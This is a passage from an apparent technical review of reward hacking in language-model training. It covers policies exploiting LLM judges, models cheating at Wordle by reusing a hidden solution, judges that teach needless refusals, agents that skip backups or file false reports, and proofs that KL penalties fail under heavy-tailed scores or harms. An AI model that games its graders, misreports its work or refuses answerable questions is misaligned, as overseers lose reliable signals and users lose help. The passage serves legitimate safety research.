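The effect of rejections spread much further when they fell on a recognizable kind of question. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and one strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously name, even though the test questions had not appeared in training. For example, it no longer named Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals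 right.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the model refused to answer 5% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states if the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% if it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges doubted the same answers. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

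In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

A harmful action that depends on the details of one task may therefore stay with that task, like a memorized wrong answer. An agent can skip backups on almost any task, so that behavior is more like a form of answer, and rewarding it on one task could well spread it to others. This is only an analogy, because the errors in these runs were wrong answers and needless refusals, not severe harms.

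The refusals also give some support to the idea that penalties for flagged harms teach general caution. Llama refused to name 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Similarly, a judge that catches some harmful actions of one kind could discourage others of that kind, including those it would miss. But the model still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states, so its new caution didn't extend beyond former states. Penalties for flagged harms wouldn't discourage a harm that the model doesn't group with any of them.

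### Deliberate search and larger runs

Random sampling finds flaws slowly, but a capable agent can search for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden somewhere they could find it. The models that cheated often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again. They did this without any training, using only memory within a single session. Two of the five models never cheated in this setup.

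If an agent finds a shortcut by reasoning about its situation, its past rate of taking that shortcut is a poor predictor of its future rate. A policy might have a one-in-a-million chance of typing a particular sequence of commands at random but a much larger chance of working out that those commands would complete the task. The exposure calculation would still apply, but with the larger probability. Lyu and colleagues measured propensity by sampling the starting policy 4,000 times, which would miss an ability that only appears on harder tasks or after training.

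Some optimization loops also need far fewer examples, because they keep the best candidate they find. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The loop kept any rewrite that brought the ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the broken version after a single proposal. Wahi's account is one engineer's report on his own systems, and it concerns rewriting instructions rather than reinforcement learning.

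The alternative is to run more training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 coding runs with more than 19.3 million sampled responses in total. An action that occurs once per million responses would be expected to appear about 19 times among them. Reaching 234 examples would take about twelve times as many responses, all in one run, which seems possible for a large developer. If the action occurs once per billion responses, more training alone is much less likely to be enough.

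In the same work, Deng and colleagues found that exposure doesn't always predict when exploitation begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a flaw, and a policy that did so more often at the start could take longer to reach onset. Onset came earlier when they sampled more responses per prompt or presented easy problems before hard ones, and it differed between repeated runs with identical settings. These findings don't contradict Lyu and colleagues' main result, which compares patterns within a run, where everything but the pattern is the same. But a count like 234 shouldn't be applied to a different training setup without a good deal of caution.

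Deng and colleagues built a small simulator that tracks, for each training problem, the chances of a correct response, an exploit or something else. Rewards on one problem can change behaviour on others, so here too an action can spread without being sampled on every problem. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the typical onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. They also used it to choose a better order for the same training problems, which let training continue 96.6% longer before exploitation took over. But the method needs a detector that recognizes exploits in the sampled responses, so it can't forecast the growth of a harm that nobody can recognize.

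### Stronger judges and stronger policies

A better judge should have a lower false-positive rate, which would reduce the exposure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested the common view that exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, so that a judge stays safe as long as it remains well ahead. The tests covered twelve combinations of two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges. The policies solved grade-school math problems and were trained without a KL penalty. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer.

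Wang measured how far each judge's acceptance of wrong answers moved from its starting level (0) toward accepting all of them (1). For the smaller policy the results were:

| Judge | Step at which the measure reached 0.3 | Level in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 23 | 0.67 |
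| OLMo 2, 1B | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 17 | 0.85 |

The larger judge in each family held up better, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

The gap didn't predict the speed of exploitation in the two comparisons Wang chose in advance. In one of them, the small policy with the 3B Qwen judge had a larger gap than the bigger policy with the 7B Qwen judge. On the gap view, exploitation should have taken at least as long there, but acceptance of wrong answers got halfway to its maximum 3.5 times sooner. The judge's own ability looks like the better explanation, but twelve combinations were too few to separate the two accounts statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about a policy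 that is clearly more capable than its judge, which is the case that matters most for future systems.

Making the policy more capable had mixed effects. Against the 7B Qwen judge, the larger policy reached the halfway point in about half as many steps, but both policies reached 0.3 at about the same time. Against the 3B judge, the larger policy was slower.

Without any planted patterns, most of these policies began exploiting their judges within a few dozen steps, probably because wrong answers to arithmetic problems are common. Early in training, roughly three quarters of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the Qwen judges initially accepted between 16% and 45% of wrong answers. The policy's exposure was therefore about an eighth to a third of all responses, far above 0.75%, the lowest exposure of any pattern that took over in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

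The errors were ordinary wrong answers, not severe harms. In one accepted solution, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. With the weakest judge, acceptance of the small policy's test answers rose from 62% to 100% while its real accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The experiment doesn't measure how much a stronger judge would help with severe harms. A larger model can learn to check written arithmetic, but it can't check whether a backup exists if the record doesn't mention one.

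## Why a KL penalty fails when the judge's scores are heavy-tailed

Several of the training runs described above had no KL penalty. Would adding one have stopped the policies from exploiting their judges? The usual argument for the penalty is that a reward model is trained on the base policy's outputs and is reliable only near them. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from those outputs.

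An early test of this idea was discouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. This "gold" score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the formula $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gold score returns to its starting value when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

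Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

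Many developers now leave the penalty out when an automatic checker supplies the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes removing it as common practice and reports that this did not cause overoptimization. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets $\beta$ to zero. So does *Learning When to Think* (2026), on the grounds that the penalty would discourage useful behaviour the base model rarely produces, such as answering quickly. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty by domain and finds that mathematics can do better with a weak one or none. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still describes KL regularization as a key ingredient of such training.

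Most of these examples involve rewards between 0 and 1, and the failure described below can't occur with such rewards. It can affect judges whose scores have no practical limit, such as a learned reward model or a judge that forecasts how many hours an action will save.

A KL penalty does limit how much *probabilities* can change. Moya and colleagues point out that a policy close to its reference must have a similar chance of exploiting the checker. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ nats changes the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so 0.02 nats can change it by at most ten percentage points. The chance of exploitation therefore stays small if both the reference's chance and the divergence are small. But an average score also depends on the size of the scores, and the KL divergence doesn't depend on size.

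### A high average score for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues makes this precise. Let $Q$ be a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, such as the distribution of the judge's scores under the base policy. Then for any target $M$, however large, and any allowance $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there is a distribution $P$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) < \epsilon.$$

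To construct $P$, we first shift the scores so that $Q$ has mean 0. We write $\bar F(t)$ for the probability under $Q$ of a score above $t$, and $F(t)$ for $1 - \bar F(t)$. We then choose a constant $c > M$ and a threshold $t > c$, and rescale the probabilities under $Q$ so that scores above $t$ have total probability $c/t$ and all other scores share the rest. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

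The new mean equals the amount of probability moved, times the average gain in score from moving it:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] = \left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right)\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[U \mid U > t] - \mathbb{E}_Q[U \mid U \le t]\Big).$$

The second factor is greater than $t$, because scores above $t$ average more than $t$ and the remaining scores average no more than 0. The mean is therefore at least $c - t\bar F(t)$ once $c/t$ exceeds $\bar F(t)$. Since $Q$ has a finite mean, $t\bar F(t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the mean is above $M$ for large enough $t$.

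The density ratio is constant within each group, so the divergence has just two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \left(1 - \frac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1 - c/t}{F(t)} + \frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The first term goes to zero because both $1 - c/t$ and $F(t)$ approach 1. The second term is at most $(c/t)\ln(1/\bar F(t))$. By the definition of a heavy tail, $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for any $a > 0$, which makes the logarithm less than $at$ and the term less than $ca$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

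Only this last step depends on the heavy tail. Raising an event's probability from $q$ to a small $p$ adds about $p\ln(p/q)$ nats of KL divergence, and if the event has a score of $t$, it raises the mean score by about $pt$. Each extra point of mean score therefore takes about $\ln(p/q)/t$ nats. Under a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the mean by a given amount takes less KL divergence when the event's score is larger.

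Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the distribution used earlier for the judge's error. They raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $c/t$. Because $t^{-0.8}$ shrinks more slowly than $1/t$, the mean keeps growing as $t$ increases. The last column of the table shows the highest mean any policy could reach at the same divergence if the scores were normal with the same variance.

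| Threshold $t$ | Base probability of exceeding $t$ | Raised to | Mean score | Divergence (nats) | Highest mean, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 16% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 907,000 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 907 million | 0.40% | 6.0 | 0.056 | 0.58 |
| 1 million | 1 in $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.0016% | 23.8 | 0.00046 | 0.053 |

From row to row the mean score rises and the divergence falls. With a probability of exactly $1/t$ the divergence would fall faster, but the mean would level off at 1.5. (The paper's figure caption gives 1, which overlooks that scores above $t$ average about $1.5t$ under this distribution.)

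At a threshold of 1,000, the policy behaves like the base policy 996 times in 1,000. Someone who read a hundred of its outputs would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one extreme output. Someone checking the scores would notice the problem much sooner, since a score above 1,000 would stand out in any log.

### Light-tailed scores

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where $Q$ is light-tailed. A bounded divergence then allows only a bounded mean, and the achievable gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

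A short proof uses the identity from the first section, where the penalized objective equals $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the optimal policy. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves the same identity for finite sets of policies.) Since a divergence is never negative, the objective is at most $\beta \ln Z$. Rearranged, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] \le \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right]$$

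for every $\beta > 0$. Here $\beta$ is just a number we are free to choose. With a light tail, the last expectation is finite when $\beta$ is large enough, which bounds the mean. As the divergence shrinks, we can choose ever larger values of $\beta$, and the right-hand side approaches the mean of $Q$. Kwa and colleagues get there differently, by showing that exponential tilting is the cheapest way to raise a mean.

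For normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ above the base policy's mean. The last column of the table uses this formula. Under a normal distribution with the table's variance, a score of 1,000 would have a rarity of about 167,000 nats, compared with 21 under the Student-t distribution. With normal scores, raising the mean through more extreme scores would therefore take more KL divergence per point.

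### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 concerns distributions of scores, but a language model chooses tokens one at a time, and the penalty applies to those choices. Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting under two conditions. First, each choice must fully determine the next state, which is true of text generation because the model appends the chosen token to the text. Second, the expected score must depend only on the final state, which here is the complete text.

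The construction multiplies the probability of every complete text by one of the two factors from Theorem 1, depending only on the text's score. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. A policy can produce the new distribution by choosing each token with the probability that the distribution gives it after the text so far. The divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence for the whole text, which is below $\epsilon$.

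The conditions suit a consequence judge that scores a finished plan before anything runs. They don't cover an agent whose tools return unpredictable results, because the agent can't make a lucky result more likely. The theorem also uses each text's average score, so the errors that matter are those the judge makes consistently on the same text. If the judge gives a text a wildly high score at random and would give it an ordinary score on a second reading, the policy can't select for that error by choosing its text.

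Corollary 1 applies when true utility $V$ is light-tailed but the judge's errors make its score $U$ heavy-tailed. In that case, there are policies whose divergence from the base policy approaches zero while their average score goes to infinity and their average true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Theorem 3 shows that such high scores are possible, and Theorem 2, applied to $V$, limits the true utility. Suppose the error follows the Student-t distribution above and $V$ is standard normal. At 0.056 nats of divergence, the average score can reach 6, but average true utility can rise by at most 0.34. At 0.00046 nats, the average score can reach 23.8, but average true utility can rise by at most 0.03.

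The corollary fails without the condition on $V$. If extremely good outcomes were common enough to give $V$ a heavy upper tail, a tiny divergence could also raise true utility enormously. The condition concerns only the upper tail, so the corollary puts no limit on how far true utility can fall.

### An objective with no maximum

When scores are heavy-tailed, the formula for the optimal policy fails because it divides by $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(U/\beta)]$, which is infinite for every $\beta$. This average is at least $e^{x/\beta}\bar F(x)$ for every $x$, and the heavy tail makes this lower bound grow without limit as $x$ increases.

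The penalized objective then has no finite maximum. To see this, discard all actions that score above some level $n$ and apply the usual formula to the rest:

$$\pi_n(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z_n} \ \text{ if } U(a) \le n, \qquad Z_n = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\,\mathbf{1}\{U \le n\}\right].$$

The log-ratio of $\pi_n$ to $\pi_0$ is $U/\beta - \ln Z_n$ wherever $\pi_n$ is positive. Averaging it under $\pi_n$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the penalty, so

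$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\|\pi_0) = \beta\ln Z_n.$$

As $n$ increases, $Z_n$ approaches $Z$, which is infinite however large $\beta$ is, so the objective grows without limit. If the tail instead falls off exponentially, like $e^{-\lambda x}$, then $Z$ is infinite only when $\beta \le 1/\lambda$, so a strong enough penalty gives the objective a maximum. With normal scores, the objective has a maximum for every $\beta$.

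When the objective has no maximum, it also doesn't determine true utility. Suppose the error is again Student-t, and $V$ is standard normal and independent of it. As $n$ grows, $\pi_n$ puts nearly all its probability on scores just below $n$, where average true utility is about $4/n$, so true utility returns to the base policy's level. Now suppose we discard the actions whose *error*, rather than score, exceeds $n$, and reweight the rest in the same way. The objective again grows without limit, but average true utility settles at $1/\beta$. The details of training determine which of these two outcomes it would approach. Discarding by score seems more natural, because it treats all actions with the same score alike and the judge supplies only the score.

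### Theorem 4 and independence

A KL penalty can work when the tails are light. Under Theorem 4, if $X$ and $V$ are both light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit and the score has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's average true utility goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero. The theorem also requires $X$ and $V$ to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues leave out of the formal statement but include in the heading above it and in their discussion.

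The proof is easy because the error $X$ and true utility $V$ are independent. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$. The first factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, and the second shifts that distribution toward ever higher values as $\beta$ shrinks. If $V$ is standard normal and the error is also normal, the average of $V$ under the optimal policy is $1/\beta$, whatever the error's variance. Some of the divergence comes from increasing the error, but true utility still rises.

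This argument works only if the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, a slightly stronger condition than the definition of "light-tailed". If the tail is exponential, no optimal policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough, so the limit is undefined.

Dependence between $V$ and $X$ can reverse the result, as it can when selection uses a threshold. For the jointly normal $V$ and $X$ considered earlier, the optimal policy changes average true utility by $(a + c)/\beta$, where $a$ is the variance of $V$ and $c$ is the covariance. With $a = 1$ and $c = -1.5$, the change is $-0.5/\beta$, so weakening the penalty lowers true utility without limit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point by splitting the reward into a true and a spurious part. In its two-outcome example, KL-penalized training lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs,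 although the reward looked predictive in the training data.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true performance decline. Kwa and colleagues explain the decline by dependence between error and true performance, since policies that seek high error may activate features that make the outputs worse. They also allow that stronger search might reveal heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

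Guarantees for KL-penalized training tend to rely on similar conditions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the performance lost when the learner's model of the reward is wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Whether training finds these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that policies with high scores and tiny divergence exist, but not that training would find them, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

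One obstacle to reaching extreme scores is that they are rare. Under the Student-t distribution, the base policy scores above 1,000 once in 907 million responses. In a run of 76,800 responses, the size Lyu and colleagues used, its highest score would typically be around 44. Training could raise the policy's scores gradually by making similar high-scoring responses more likely. The policy might also infer what the judge rewards and produce an extreme score without that gradual training. The theorem does not show that either would happen.

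The objective itself also doesn't favour a low divergence. At $\beta = 1$, the policy in the table with a threshold of 1,000 has a mean score of 6.0 and a divergence of 0.056 nats, so its objective is about 5.9. A policy that *always* scores above 1,000 has a mean of about 1,500 and a divergence of 20.6 nats, so its objective is about 1,479. With a fixed $\beta$, the objective therefore favours exploiting the judge in every response, where possible, over doing so once in 250. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will go to infinity together, which could even let true utility rise.

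The effect of an enormous score also depends on the training method. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so an enormous score earns about the same advantage as a merely large one. But an enormous score can also leave the ordinary responses in the group with almost identical advantages, and the policy then learns almost nothing about which of them was better.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO for up to 1,500 steps with $\beta = 1$, using scores from a small reward model. They used a stronger reward model, not involved in training, as the measure of true quality. To make the training scores heavy-tailed, they raised their absolute values to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept the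 signs. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes, so at the eighth power a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

With the stretched scores and a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of stretching them, gave a similar pattern. So training can go wrong under a KL penalty when scores are heavy-tailed. But the collapse came as the divergence grew, which is closer to the expectation that score and divergence rise together than to Theorem 1, whose policies barely diverge from the base policy. The power transformation also turns a score of 0.5 into 0.004, which nearly erases the differences among ordinary responses. Some of the collapse may come from this loss of information rather than from the extreme scores.

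Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to attack an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. They did not alter its scores, so the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. They passed the policy's tokens directly to the reward model, without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the reward model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then declined. However, the attack gave the policy unusual access to the reward model, and both experiments used another imperfect model to measure quality.

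### A fixed divergence target

Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. The divergence then can't grow without limit, and by Theorem 2 neither can a light-tailed true utility. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that true utility would probably end up near the base policy's level in this case. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the judge, and how large the judge's error is in each exploit. To raise the score without raising the divergence, the policy can make the exploits more severe, but it must then either exploit the judge less often or lower the quality of its responses. Once the score is large, lowering quality reduces it far less than exploiting the judge less often would.

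We can check this with numbers. Let $V$ be standard normal and let the error have the Student-t distribution, independent of $V$. The policy has 1 nat of divergence to divide between raising average quality and raising the probability of errors above a threshold $t$. Because of the independence, the two costs add. The best division for each threshold is:

| Errors the policy exploits | How often | Average true utility | Average score |
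|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Above 10 | 21% | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| Above 100 | 9.6% | 0.077 | 14 |
| Above 1,000 | 5.9% | 0.012 | 89 |

As the available errors get larger, the policy exploits them less often, but it also uses less of its KL budget to improve quality. Suppose it has used its whole budget of one nat on quality and now moves 0.01 nats to exploiting errors above 1,000. It loses about 0.007 points of quality and gains roughly 1.2 points of score from the errors. Almost the entire budget therefore goes to exploitation, and true utility falls back nearly to the base policy's level of 0.

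This supports the argument as a claim about the best-scoring policy at a fixed divergence. A policy must still encounter errors above 1,000 before it can trade quality for them. Independence also keeps the result mild, because the exploits here add no value but do no damage.

Kwa and colleagues describe one objective that would directly favour the low-divergence policies. It applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the policy's *average* score and then subtracts the KL penalty. Once the average score is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. All near-optimal policies then have almost no divergence and almost no gain in true utility. Limiting the score of each individual action has a very different effect.

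### Clipping the scores

If every score lies in an interval of width $B$, a policy with divergence $D$ can raise its average score by at most $B\sqrt{D/2}$. For scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.056 nats allows a gain of at most 0.17. The failure in Theorem 1 can't occur then, because the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

The limit has to be fairly tight to help. With the Student-t scores clipped at 1,000, a policy can still reach an average score of 4.0 at 0.056 nats, about seven times what any policy could reach with normal scores. With the 1-nat budget, cutting errors off at 10 in the same calculation gives an average true utility of 0.54, compared with 0.012 when the policy can exploit errors above 1,000.

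Clipping does no harm when the size of a score carries little information about what the developer wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can do harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with the trading agent mentioned in the first section. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days out of a thousand and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. The risky strategy loses about 3 a day on average. If a developer clips daily results to between −10 and 10, the risky strategy's average score becomes 1.99, nearly twice that of the safe one. Training would then favour the strategy that eventually ruins the firm, even though the unclipped numbers were accurate.

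Theorem 1 depends only on the upper tail of the scores, so a developer could cap the gains a judge forecasts and leave the losses uncapped. With gains capped at 10, the risky strategy would still score −3. However, actions with enormous real benefits would get no more credit than moderately good ones. A judge that wrongly forecasts an enormous loss could also rule out a good action.

A cap also doesn't change which action scores highest. Suppose that once in a million attempts, the base policy files the false report that convinced the judge of a 500-hour saving. Without a cap, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ almost always files the report. With a cap of 20, the report still scores twice as much as an honest database move, but at $\beta = 1$ it stays about 45 times rarer than the honest move. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy almost always files the report again. So the cap makes the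 penalty useful, but the penalty is still needed. Neither depends on how much damage skipping the backup does, and that action scores 10.5, so it never reaches the cap.

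## Why a KL penalty does not limit the size of a missed harm

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies only when scores are heavy-tailed, and a missed harm leaves them light-tailed. Moving the database without a backup scores 10.5, half a point above the careful move, however harmful losing the database would be. So the theorem as published gives no reason to worry about missed harms. They fall under a case that Kwa and colleagues set aside in a footnote as unusual, where the score is light-tailed but the error and true utility are both heavy-tailed.

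The proof, however, works for any heavy-tailed quantity, and real harm can be one.

### The same theorem for harms

Let $H$ be the real harm done by an action that the base policy picks, and suppose that $H$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Putting $H$ in place of the score in Theorem 1 gives a new statement: for any $M$, however large, and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there is a policy $\pi$ with

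$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) < \epsilon.$$

Kwa and colleagues do not take this step, but it needs no new mathematics. It uses the same construction, but groups actions by harm instead of by score. If harm and score are independent under the base policy, the distribution of scores does not change. The logged scores therefore show no sign of this policy, whereas they would reveal a policy that exploits enormous scores.

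For a light-tailed harm there is a limit. The inequality that proved Theorem 2 holds for harms too, and with $\lambda$ written for $1/\beta$ it becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda H}\right] \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) describes such bounds as a duality between exponential integrals and relative entropy, another name for KL divergence.

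The limit is looser when the tail is heavier. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the limit for normal scores, $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, applies to any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The same limit applies to harms with such tails. With $\sigma$ at 100 hours, a divergence of 0.1 nats can raise expected harm by at most 45 hours. If the harm follows an exponential distribution, 0.1 nats can raise its mean by at most 52%. Mroueh points out that no better training algorithm can beat the limit for rewards, and that only fatter tails would allow a larger gain. Fatter tails in the distribution of harm likewise remove the protection this limit provides.

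With a heavy tail, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. A tighter inequality would not help, because the harm version of Theorem 1 shows that no finite limit exists.

Risk managers ran into this problem before AI researchers did. To guard against errors in their model of losses, they compute the highest average loss under any model within a given KL divergence of it. *What's in a ball?* (2015) reports that when the original model is heavy-tailed, any KL limit above zero, however small, allows models with an infinite average loss. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) adds that if the original losses follow a power law, the limit always allows a power law with a heavier tail.

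The heavier power law can look quite innocent. Suppose harms follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 and a smallest value of 1 hour, so that the mean is 3 hours. Moving from index $\alpha$ to index $\alpha'$ takes

$$\ln\frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha'} - 1$$

nats. Going from 1.5 to 1 therefore takes 0.095 nats, and at index 1 the mean is infinite. The median harm rises only from 1.6 hours to 2.

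*What's in a ball?* calls this sort of worst-case analysis overly pessimistic unless one accepts that the true average loss might be infinite. This criticism partly applies to trained policies too, because training selects for high scores rather than high harm.

Here $H$ has to be the *average* harm of each action, because a policy chooses actions but not their outcomes. Its tail has to come from differences between actions. If every way of moving a database carried the same small risk of a ruinous loss, training could not change the expected harm, however heavy the tail of that loss. In the database example, the only two ways to do the move have average harms of 0.05 and 500 hours, so expected harm cannot exceed 500 hours at any divergence, even though a single loss can reach 50,000 hours.

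The records of nuclear accidents and cyber losses don't separate the two sources of variation, so they can't show that average harm is heavy-tailed across an agent's possible actions. It plausibly is for an agent with broad permissions, which could delete a test file, a customer's records or all of the firm's storage with commands of similar length, but nobody seems to have measured it. If even one action had infinite average harm, as a tail index below 1 would imply, the base policy's expected harm would already be infinite, and training could not increase it.

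### Frequency and severity

A KL budget restricts how often the policy takes an action. How bad the action is does not enter into it. If the base policy takes an action with probability $q$, then the highest probability $p$ that a budget of $D$ nats allows is the solution of

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = D.$$

This example uses a KL budget of 0.1 nats. For comparison, drawing two samples from the base policy and keeping the better one uses at most 0.19 nats, by a formula Mroueh proves, and at most doubles the probability of any action. Each row of the table describes a different harmful action, and each action has an expected harm of 1 hour under the base policy.

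| Base probability | Harm (hours) | Rate that 0.1 nats allows | Expected harm at that rate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 0.95% | 95,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.68% | 6.8 million |

The second action can go from once in a million to once in 84. If an action's base probability is ten times lower and its harm ten times greater, the allowed rate falls by only a fifth, so the expected harm grows nearly eightfold. This happens because the allowed rate depends on the logarithm of the base probability, while the expected harm rises in direct proportion to how harmful the action is.

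Under an exponential tail, using the KL budget on the worse action lowers the expected harm instead. If harms of a million hours have a probability of one in a million, harms of ten million hours have a probability of one in $10^{60}$. The budget of 0.1 nats would then allow the worse action 0.077% of the time, for an expected harm of about 7,700 hours, compared with 12,000 for the milder action.

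With a larger budget, the policy can take the action every time. This requires $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats is enough for any action with a base probability above $e^{-K}$. A one-in-a-million action requires about 13.8 nats, and skipping the backup, which the base policy does 5% of the time, requires about 3.

The penalty can hinder exploits made of gibberish. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that an open reward model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2 that producing it just 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence. But destructive commands tend to be short and fluent. A ten-token command has a probability of about one in a million if each token has a probability of one in four.

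Developers usually set a penalty weight rather than a limit on divergence, but the weight implies a limit. If training starts from the base policy and never lowers the penalized objective, the divergence can't exceed the gain in score divided by $\beta$. Moya and colleagues derive this for a checker that gives 0 or 1. If the checker accepts half of the base policy's responses, the score can rise by at most 0.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.04 the divergence can't exceed 12.5 nats. That would still let the policy always do something the base policy does once in 268,000 times.

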